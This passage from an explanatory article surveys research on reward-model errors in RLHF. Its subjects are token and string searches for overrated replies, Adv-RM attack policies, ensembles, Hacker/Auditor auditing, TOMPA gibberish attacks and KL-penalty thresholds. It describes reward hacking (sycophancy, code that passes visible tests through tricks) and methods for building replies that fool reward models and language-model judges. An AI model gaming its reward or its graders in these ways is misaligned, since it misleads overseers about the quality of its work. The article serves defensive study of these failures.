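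But the Llama-based model is no worse at recognizing harm in full replies. It scores 92.7 percent on RewardBench's safety section, and the Gemma-based model scores 92.2 percent. So a large difference in how well the models learned harmlessness does not explain why code is at the bottom of one list and violence is at the bottom of the other.

The appendix also points to a different explanation for the group names. The researchers added each token's scores for "best thing" and "worst thing" and ranked the sums. Most of the Gemma-based model's twenty lowest were names of groups, including "Germans", "Whites" and "whites" as well as "Asians", "Africans" and "Jews". A judge who reasonably thought that no group of people belongs in an answer to either question would produce much the same list. This explanation fits the Llama-based model less well, since that model's lowest sums belong to words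 for gay people, lesbians, Jews, Muslims and Mexicans, with "Republicans" the only obvious exception. Harmlessness data may well explain part of the pattern, but the search doesn't isolate its effect. A direct test would train two reward models from one base, with and without the harmlessness pairs, and compare their scores for words such as "gays" and "whites" on the same prompt.

Matched tests exist for related biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) places "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before otherwise identical replies and checks whether the reward model's preferences shift. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares stereotyped continuations with anti-stereotyped ones that fit the context equally well. Of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational stereotypes, and none preferred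 the anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotypes and seven preferred the anti-stereotypes, with the latter group ranking highest on RewardBench. A model can therefore give a low score to the bare name of a racial group without favoring racist statements about it.

A third design, used in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), keeps the reply fixed and changes the race or gender in the prompt, so the per-prompt constant affects the comparison. A recent Skywork model gave identical replies higher scores under the white and male prompts. That difference would not affect reinforcement learning, because it is between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. On the paper's other measure, replies scored higher under the prompt they were written for than under its counterpart, so reinforcement learning would reward a policy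 for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender.

### Values inherited from the base model

One model's preference for "love" and another's for "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. In a January 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

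For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if the models treat these words as good things rather than favoring them in any context. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten best tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Results from a second dictionary were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both the best and the worst thing, so this difference is hard to interpret as a value.

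The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models from which developers had built the reward models. The exact solution for the ideal policy can be solved for the reward, so the log ratio of any two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one into the other. In practice the ratio is largest for junk. If Gemma gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, though neither model will ever write it. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

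score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure put all ten at the top.

In a comparison of a small Llama with a small Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The base versions of the small models, which had no instruction training, differed in the same way on agency and communion words.

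This doesn't prove that the reward models inherited the difference, since their training data might have varied too. Christian and colleagues describe the "love" and "freedom" models as having the same preference data, but the model cards show different first-stage mixtures. They got much better evidence by training a Llama and a Gemma on identical preference pairs and settings, repeating the token search every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through and never closed. Roughly 100,000 pairs from a different dataset removed most of it. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 pairs.

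A likely reason is that preference data rarely include a choice between love and freedom. When the preference pairs don't determine how tokens should rank, the reward model partly keeps the ranking it started with. As a small example, "Sonder" was also among the top tokens of the Gemma model trained only on Skywork data.

Neither answer is an error, so a tester who found this difference would have nothing to fix. But the same runs also turned up odd results. At the end of training, the Llama model's top token was "groot", and ".SUCCESS" came third. The Qwen model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", most of the word "merchantability", which is common in software licenses.

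### Searching for longer strings

An exhaustive search stops being practical almost at once. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion replies of two tokens and 17 quadrillion of three. For these lengths and beyond, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had devised to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It works on a string of fixed length:

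1. Start with any string, such as a row of x's, and choose a target score. The loss is the squared difference between the reward model's score and the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position. It gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
3. Make a batch of promising swaps and run the reward model on the resulting strings.
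4. Keep the best one and repeat.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Unlike the one-token search, this method needs access to the reward model's weights. It can also get stuck on a string that scores well below the best one.

On the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, searches for high-scoring three-token replies to the prompt about the greatest thing found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.45. The word "LIFE" alone scored at most 3.86. The unclosed bold mark (**) and the full stop therefore added at least 5.5 points, which is more than the gap between "love" and many mediocre answers. Perhaps they make the reply look more like the finished chatbot answers in the training data.

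At the other extreme, the search combined code fragments with "Jews" for both the greatest-thing and worst-thing prompts. This matches the summed scores from the one-token search.

The researchers then dropped "in one word" from the prompt and searched for longer replies. When the prompt asked for the best thing, a search starting from a row of x's reached 9.68 with "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" When it asked for the worst thing, the high-scoring replies contained claims that the matter was debatable, and one included "This famous response WINS!" A search for low scores, starting from a list of the single words the model scored highest, reached −16.25 with fragments of code.

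In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues cite these strings as preliminary evidence that one-token findings carry over to longer replies. The themes recur, but the jump from "LIFE" to "** LIFE." is a reason not to rely on the exact rankings. A policy normally writes punctuated, often formatted sentences, and a reward model learns from replies like these, so a lone token is out of distribution even when it is a good answer. Its score may reveal an association the reward model has learned, but it can't predict how much that association will affect a paragraph's score, or whether the policy will ever write the word there.

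The longer strings have a different weakness as evidence of reward hacking. The researchers report no scores for ordinary replies to the same prompts. If a plain sentence about love also scores 9.7, the garbled one scores no higher, and reinforcement learning would do little to push a policy that starts out writing plain sentences toward garbled text.

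## Training a policy to find replies that one reward model overrates

A language model can do the searching instead of an algorithm that swaps tokens. Reinforcement learning against a reward model will lead it to high-scoring replies that a policy can write. But most high-scoring replies are good, so the tester needs a way to pick out the overrated ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at Nvidia and Georgia Tech, 2025) uses a second reward model for this. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attack policy to write replies that the target reward model scores above a threshold and the second model scores low. The researchers then added these replies to the target model's training data as examples of bad answers.

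### The attack policy's reward

The researchers first rescale both reward models so that each has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let R₁ be the target's score for a reply and R₂ the second model's. The attack policy earns

R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ > T(x), and
R₁ − 25 otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's replies to the prompt x. A reply therefore passes if the target scores it above an ordinary reply to the same prompt, and the target's per-prompt constant makes no difference. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, depending on tuning. (The paper subtracts a constant C and then sets C to −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. Since C is supposed to make failed attacks earn less than successful ones, it has to work as a penalty of 25.)

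With λ = 10 and T = 0, three replies would earn:

| Target's score | Second model's score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.2 + 15 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 − 10 | −8.8 |
| −0.3 | Any | −0.3 − 25 | −25.3 |

Only the reply with scores of 1.2 and −1.5 looks like an error by the target. If both models score a reply highly, it is probably good.

Without the threshold, the attack policy could get a high reward by writing rubbish that both models score low. A reply with scores of −2 and −3 would get 28 points, more than any reply in the table. The large λ matters too, because with λ = 1, a reply that both models rate well, with scores of 4 and 1.5, would get 2.5 points and beat one with scores of 0.5 and −1.5.

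A large λ also gives the attack policy little incentive to push the target's score far past the threshold, because lowering the second model's score by one point adds ten times as much to the policy's reward as raising the target's score by one point. In one of the paper's experiments, the target gave the attacks scores similar to those of ordinary replies. Because the target rates these bad replies as normal rather than superb, reinforcement learning would not quickly move a policy toward them, but the reward would not discourage them either.

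After training, a filter keeps only the replies that pass the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96 relative to the starting model's replies. If the values for the starting model's replies follow a bell curve, about 2.5 percent of them would exceed that z-score. Suppose they average −1 with a standard deviation of 6. The filter then keeps the reply that earned 16.2, which has a z-score of 2.9, and removes the one that earned −8.8, which has a z-score of −1.3.

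### How often the attacks were bad replies

Bukharin and colleagues began with a synthetic test like the one Gao and colleagues had designed. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied the gold reward and relabelled a public preference dataset. The target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter models trained on those labels, and they differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack met the strict definition of success if the target scored it above the average for ordinary replies and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. (The paper describes this as the bottom 5 percent, but for a bell curve it is the bottom 2.5 percent.)

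By this definition, 93 percent of attacks on 128 training prompts succeeded, as did all attacks on test prompts. These rates count only selected attacks, since the researchers sampled four per prompt and kept the one with the largest disagreement. Success on the training prompts fell to 73 percent without the filter, to 16 percent with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

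Ordinary reinforcement learning against the same target was much worse at finding errors. After a policy had been trained for three times the optimal length, only 1 to 3 percent of its replies met the strict definition. Many of the replies had quirks such as too much formatting but were otherwise good.

The researchers then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs of replies per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged replies to 128 prompts, and their verdicts counted only if they stayed the same when the order of the replies was reversed.

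| Target | Successful according to people (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama 405B (%) | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | Replies that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 | Missing punctuation |

With so few pairs, the gap between 83 and 79 percent is not meaningful. The 24 percent is more interesting, because Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks also fool language-model judges, which would make the judges underestimate success. That seems likely here, because gibberish deep inside a long reply is easy to overlook, and Llama 405B belongs to the same family as the model on which the 70B target was built.

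Judges can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. One of the comparison methods, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. DeepSeek-R1 judged 56 percent of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model successful, but people put the figure at 20 percent and Llama 405B at 2 percent. A success rate from a single language-model judge is therefore hard to interpret without some human judgments of the same pairs.

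Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models did not transfer between them. The method explains part of this result, because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model as its second model, which trained the policy to write replies that the 70B model scores low. The failure of attacks on the 70B model to transfer to the 340B model is better evidence that the two have different weaknesses, since the second model in that attack was one private to Nvidia.

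All these attacks are at least partly readable, whereas *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) looks for high scores outside ordinary language altogether.

### Errors that disagreement misses

To see what a second model can and can't reveal, write each score as the reply's true quality q, plus an error c that both models share, plus an error u that belongs to one model:

R₁ = q + c + u₁ and R₂ = q + c + u₂.

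In the plain difference R₁ − R₂, the shared error cancels. With λ = 10, the attack policy's reward for a reply above the threshold becomes

R₁ − 10R₂ = −9(q + c) + u₁ − 10u₂.

If both models overrate a bad reply with q = −2 by 3 points, each gives it a score of 1, and the attack policy receives a reward of −9. Training therefore pushes the attack policy away from errors that the models share.

The term −10u₂ causes a different problem, because the reward is also high when the second model underrates a good reply. Suppose q = 0.5, the target scores the reply correctly, and the second model scores it 2 points too low. The attack policy gets a reward of 0.5 + 15 = 15.5, almost as much as for the genuine error in the first table, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases. This may explain some of the roughly 20 percent of attacks on the Nemotron models that people did not confirm.

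Small disagreements are even less informative. In the synthetic test, disagreement between the two models correlated with the gold reward at only −0.05 among ordinary replies, compared with −0.70 among the attack policy's replies. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that developers should use large disagreements to find bad replies, but that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training would mostly add noise. The −0.70 correlation is less surprising than it looks because the target scored both sets of replies about equally. A large disagreement therefore usually meant a low score from the second model, which had learned from the gold model's labels.

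Adding reward models doesn't fix errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the models' scores can detect a shared error without further assumptions. For example, if three models all score a reply at 2, its true quality may be 2, with no error, or −1, with a shared error of 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so the tester needs outside evidence of quality.

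Outside evidence also contains errors. If a tester estimates each model's error by subtracting the score of one trusted judge, that judge's noise enters every estimate and looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two judges with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model. The covariance between the two sets of estimates then equals the covariance of the real errors, without the judges' noise. Human annotators provided an outside check in Adv-RM's evaluation, but they don't check the replies it adds to the training data, because the method labels those replies bad automatically.

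### Ensembles as a defence

Developers can also use several reward models directly, by combining their scores into one reward for the policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Invented scores from three models show how these differ, with a variance weight of 0.5:

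| Reply | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Bad, fools one model | 3.0, 0.2, −0.1 | 1.03 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| Bad, fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Averaging still ranks the reply that one model overrates above the good reply, while the two cautious rules rank it below. All three rules select the reply that every model overrates. As Coste and colleagues note, taking the lowest score protects against overrating only if at least one model doesn't overrate the reply.

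The per-prompt constant also matters again under the cautious rules. Suppose one model scores two replies to a prompt at 12 and 11, while another scores them at 1 and 2. Because the first model's constant is higher, the lower score for each reply always comes from the second model, and the first model's scores have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to the training loss, η(r_chosen + r_rejected)² with a small η, that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

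Their study, from Google, measured how much the members of an ensemble differ. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models for each task. On held-out preference data, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations below one percentage point on the two tasks with human preferences. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 replies, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time.

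Reward models from the same pretraining run gave more similar scores, even to replies that models from other runs scored lower. An ensemble should therefore combine models from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection on a summarization task, replies chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's replies 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so all three figures may be too high.

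Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles still failed in ways that all their members shared. In a dataset of helpful dialogue, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50 percent of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for text far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

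A formula in the paper by Afrin and Shihab shows how little extra models help when their errors are correlated. If J models have equal error variance and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging them is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them would ever be worth more than two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, with a guarantee for ensembles of unbiased models but none against mistakes they share.

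The same failure appeared when language models served as graders. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems with rewards from several graders at once. The policy's accuracy improved at first, but the run still ended in overoptimization, as it had with a single grader, although the curve was smoother.

### Retraining on the attacks

To repair the reward model, Adv-RM turns each attack into a preference pair. The attack is the rejected reply, and the chosen reply is an ordinary one that the target scored above average for the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, though errors that the target shared with the second model could have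 survived every round.

They tested the repair on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three public models they had attacked. Language models judged the trained policies on 128 held-out prompts. By that measure, a policy trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the ordinary model. The ordinary policy peaked after about 80 steps, so these runs were short. In the synthetic test, the repair raised the highest gold reward only slightly and mainly kept it from falling much afterwards. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from the repair, but knowing that requires a trusted measure of quality during training.

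It's less clear how much of the benefit came from targeting the model's particular errors. RRM, which takes its extra rejected replies from other prompts and needs no attack, also made training much more stable, though less so than Adv-RM. So part of the gain probably comes from training the reward model on bad replies unlike those in the usual data, whether or not they target its errors. The two methods can be combined.

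The repair raised the overall RewardBench score only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 64.0 percent on the hard chat pairs but fell from 97.2 to 96.1 percent on the easy ones and from 85.4 to 85.1 percent on the safety pairs. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would therefore miss how differently the original and repaired reward models behave under reinforcement learning.

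Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. This fits the weaknesses in the public models, where a single trick such as repeating the prompt could account for many successful attacks. Two rounds worked best, with little gain from a third.

The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, three times the 224 hours of ordinary training. The total matches the time for one initial reward model (32 hours), two rounds of attack and retraining (224 hours each) and one final policy (192 hours). It apparently leaves out training a second reward model, which a developer without a suitable one would also have to do.

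### An independent comparison

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, ran Adv-RM against their own method, which also trains an attack policy but doesn't use a second reward model. Their attack policy, the Hacker, tries to raise the target's score without alerting a classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the target's internal representation of a reply and estimates the probability A that its quality is genuine. The two train against each other. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

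R · A^γ,

with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a reply with A = 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4 percent. (This works only if scores are positive. A suspicious reply with a score of −3 would move up to about −0.13.)

The table shows three kinds of reward hacking by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests with a trick instead of solving the problem.

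| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Reply length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Hacker and Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Adv-RM removed 20 of the 33.5 points of sycophancy that ordinary training had added, and about two-fifths of the code gaming. It was only slightly better than a plain ensemble at both. Beigi and colleagues attribute its limits to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. This is plausible for sycophancy, which annotators often reward, but isolating the cause would require another experiment, running Adv-RM with a second reward model trained on different preferences. Beigi and colleagues also had more reason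 to tune their own competing method than Adv-RM.

Retraining on the Hacker's replies did a little better than Adv-RM, so a search without a second model can find useful errors. Most of the remaining improvement came from the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every reply during training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training. The product of a fixed score and a fixed probability is another fixed reward, and a policy trained against it for long enough might find its errors too.

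### Attacks with a known right answer

Other methods avoid the second model by constructing replies whose relative quality is known in advance. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used the fact that random damage seldom improves a text. They misspelled, swapped or inserted words in training replies and penalized the reward model whenever the damaged reply y′ scored higher than the original y:

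penalty = max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

A test of the result used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that all the paper's reward models ranked correctly. The search edited the rejected replies step by step, keeping the edits that raised the score most, until a reply outscored the chosen one or 512 steps had passed. Simple edits such as typos and duplicated words succeeded 93 percent of the time against an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, and token swaps guided by the model's gradients succeeded 95 percent of the time. Training on a combination of attacks reduced these rates to 63 and 65 percent and nearly tripled the average number of steps needed.

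But the combined training barely helped against swaps that a separate language model had proposed as plausible in context. The success rate of these swaps fell from 99 to 97 percent, although the attack needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently, like the one Wu and colleagues used, helped even less against each of the three attacks. Tamber and colleagues note that the Adv-RM study never tested its repaired models against such standard attacks, so resistance to Adv-RM's own attack policy may not carry over to those attacks.

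The repaired reward models also gave somewhat better results in reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and β = 0.02, Gemini 3 Flash preferred replies from the policy trained on the repaired model in 46 percent of comparisons and replies from the policy trained on the unrepaired one in 40 percent, with ties in the remaining 14 percent. The policy trained on the repaired model also drifted less from its starting point. A version with stronger adversarial training had a worse loss on ordinary preference data than the unrepaired model but produced an equally good policy.

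Adv-RM looks only for replies that score too high, while the 2023 proposal also covered unexpectedly low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for both. To find good replies that score too low, they start with a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, they take its most likely next tokens and choose one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad replies that score too high, they train a policy on the same data with the preferences reversed and choose tokens that raise the reward. The policy that wrote a reply determines whether it is labelled good or bad, so the method doesn't need a second reward model.

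Simpler methods, such as random edits or asking a language model to change a named attribute, found overrated bad replies about as well as the guided search did. The guided search was most useful for finding underrated good replies, which the simpler methods mostly missed. Retraining on the errors made the reward models less sensitive, on average, to padding, misspellings, capital letters and repetition, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary pairs. However, the policies learn what counts as good from the same preference data as the reward model. If annotators favored flattery, a flattering reply would count as good, and the search would not report its high score as an error.

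Reward model mistakes can be labelled more reliably on tasks with checkable answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to turn correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones that a reward model still accepts, and trains the reward model to catch them. The reward for both depends on whether the altered step is actually wrong, so a mistake can be identified even if every reward model makes it.

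## Gibberish that outscores good answers

A tester needs neither a second reward model nor a known right answer to tell that a high score for a plainly meaningless reply is a mistake. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a search method on this idea, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA). Their paper, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, was titled *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* in its April version. They tested TOMPA on the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The stronger of two variants produced 800 pieces of gibberish, all of which outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

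### Searching through a scrambled vocabulary

An attack policy that starts out as a chatbot tends to write readable text, as Adv-RM's attackers mostly did. TOMPA scrambles the attacker's output before the reward model receives it:

1. The attacker, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, writes eight replies to a prompt.
2. A fixed mapping turns each token into another one.
3. The reward model scores the resulting text as a reply to the original prompt.
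4. The scores train the attacker, while the mapping and the reward model stay the same.

Language models represent tokens as numbers, and different model families number them differently. The first variant, identity token mapping, keeps the attacker's token numbers but decodes them with the reward model's vocabulary. When Qwen3-8B attacked a Llama-based reward model, a number that stands for an everyday word in Qwen's vocabulary might stand for a fragment of code in Llama's. The second variant, random permutation, shuffles the vocabulary once, so each token always turns into the same other token.

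Either way, fluent English usually comes out as nonsense, and the tester doesn't have to separate overrated replies from good ones. (In principle, the attacker could learn the permutation like a cipher and write good answers through it. The published examples show nothing of the kind.)

The attacker learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO, the traditional algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a reply will score. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The advantage of reply i, with score r_i, is

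A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

A reply's advantage is the z-score of its reward within the group, so the per-prompt constant cancels. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains that every token in a reply shares the same advantage, and that a group with identical scores provides no training signal.

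Suppose seven scrambled replies score −19 and the eighth scores −11. The average is −18 and the standard deviation is 2.65, so the eighth reply gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The attacker learns to write more like the eighth reply, even though all eight are terrible. The search can therefore start from replies that score far below any sensible answer.

The search needs only the reward model's score, because the gradients come from the attacker's own probabilities. Anyone who can submit text and read the score could run it, whereas the token-swapping algorithm that Christian and colleagues used requires access to the reward model's weights. The search does need many scores. The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the April version describes ten passes over them, or 800,000 scored replies.

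### Scores on two reward models

The researchers tested the trained attackers on 100 other prompts, with eight replies to each. They counted an attack as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The two targets were Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which ranked sixth.

| Replies | Llama-based: average score | Llama-based: success (%) | Qwen-based: average score | Qwen-based: success (%) |
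|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0 | −7.94 | 1.0 |
| Identity token mapping | 33.64 | 97.6 | 16.86 | 97.9 |
| Random permutation | 43.78 | 100 | 14.81 | 92.9 |

The largest average gap is 43.78 − 17.48 = 26.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large absurdly implies that about four people in a trillion would prefer GPT-5's answer.

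For a test prompt about the worst thing about being a graduate student, the identity-mapping attack produced scraps of several languages, repeatedly including the Czech word for "everything". This output scored 36.50, while GPT-5's answer scored 28.75. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the random-permutation attack repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

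Random permutation failed 57 times on the Qwen-based model, and 48 of those failures came from six prompts where all eight replies failed. Perhaps the gibberish scores about the same on every prompt, and fails where GPT-5's answer scores unusually well.

### What the random-token control rules out

Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both reward models, so the models don't give high scores to all text unlike their training data. On the Llama-based model, none of 800 random replies succeeded, so the true success rate of random text is probably below 0.4 percent. A tester is therefore unlikely to find high-scoring gibberish by chance, even though it exists.

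The random permutation does not produce high scores by itself. Before training, replies scrambled by it averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, worse than random tokens, and only 1.1 percent succeeded. The permutation never changed, so the rise to 43.78 must have come from training.

Neither comparison identifies which property of the strings raises the score. The successful replies repeat a few fragments over and over, while random tokens rarely repeat. A tester could repeat randomly chosen fragments in the same pattern to see whether repetition alone is enough, or shuffle a successful reply to see whether order matters.

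Length also seems to affect the score. Zhang and colleagues truncated the identity-mapping replies at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the results. The shortest pieces averaged below zero, and the average stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 points at 1,792 tokens to more than 30 at the full 2,048.

The researchers conclude that the reward model's score depends on sequence length. But the decisive tokens could instead be near the end, because cutting a reply short also removes its ending, and the attacker received scores only for complete replies. Scoring the last 256 tokens on their own would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, GRPO would reinforce the first 1,792 tokens as strongly as the last 256, because they share one advantage.

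### Whether an ordinary policy would get there

In ordinary training, the reward model scores the policy's output directly, without a mapping in between. The policy would have to start from sensible answers and learn to write the gibberish itself. Zhang and colleagues report no run without a mapping, so the evidence on whether a policy would do so is indirect.

The route looks difficult. Random tokens score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, so a policy that started replacing its answers with nonsense would probably lose reward long before it found a string that gained any. Even the successful identity-mapping strings score poorly until they are nearly complete. TOMPA avoids this obstacle because its attacker starts with gibberish and only has to raise its score.

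An ordinary policy would also be very unlikely to write some of these strings. The reply about graduate students keeps repeating a reserved token in Llama's vocabulary that has no ordinary use. This is probably because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's and the researchers, according to the April version, changed every token number past the end of Llama's list to the last valid one. A developer could strip reserved tokens from replies before scoring them, but that probably wouldn't stop the stronger attack, whose example relies on programming terms, foreign words and punctuation.

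Ordinary training against a similar reward model has given much better results. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B against a reward model from the same Skywork series, also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy's average on three chat benchmarks rose from 7.1 to 33.1, which a policy writing gibberish could hardly have achieved. Training lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59.7 to 55.6. The researchers did find reward hacking in their trained policies, but it took readable forms such as bullet lists and engagement bait.

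### When a KL penalty blocks the exploit

In most RLHF runs, the KL penalty is a further obstacle. How strong would it have to be to make gibberish unprofitable?

Suppose the reference model gives each token of the string a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Each token then adds 10 to the KL divergence, measured in units called nats, and the whole string adds 2,048 × 10 = 20,480. A policy that always wrote this string, instead of answers as good as GPT-5's, would gain 26.3 points of reward and pay a penalty of 20,480β. The two cancel when

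β = 26.3 / 20,480 ≈ 0.0013.

The ideal policy almost never writes the string when β is above this value and almost always writes it when β is below. The change is abrupt because the log odds of the string against ordinary answers are 26.3/β − 20,480, which rises from −249 at β = 0.0013 to +67 at β = 0.00128.

The figure of 10 nats is an assumption, but an earlier search found almost exactly that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a gradient-guided token search to find 133-token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha overrates. Under the chatbot Llama 2 7B, their best string had a log-probability of −1,339.70, or 10.07 nats per token. It scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own replies. Writing it in 1 percent of replies would cost 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. That string would stop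 paying once β exceeded about 0.0014. (The closeness to 0.0013 is a coincidence, since the two reward models have different scales.)

For TOMPA's strings, 10 nats may be too high. Language models are good at predicting repetition, so once a fragment has appeared several times, each further copy costs little. The break-even β rises accordingly:

| Average cost per token (nats) | Random permutation (gain of 26.3) | Identity token mapping (gain of 16.2) |
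|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.0043 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.0079 |

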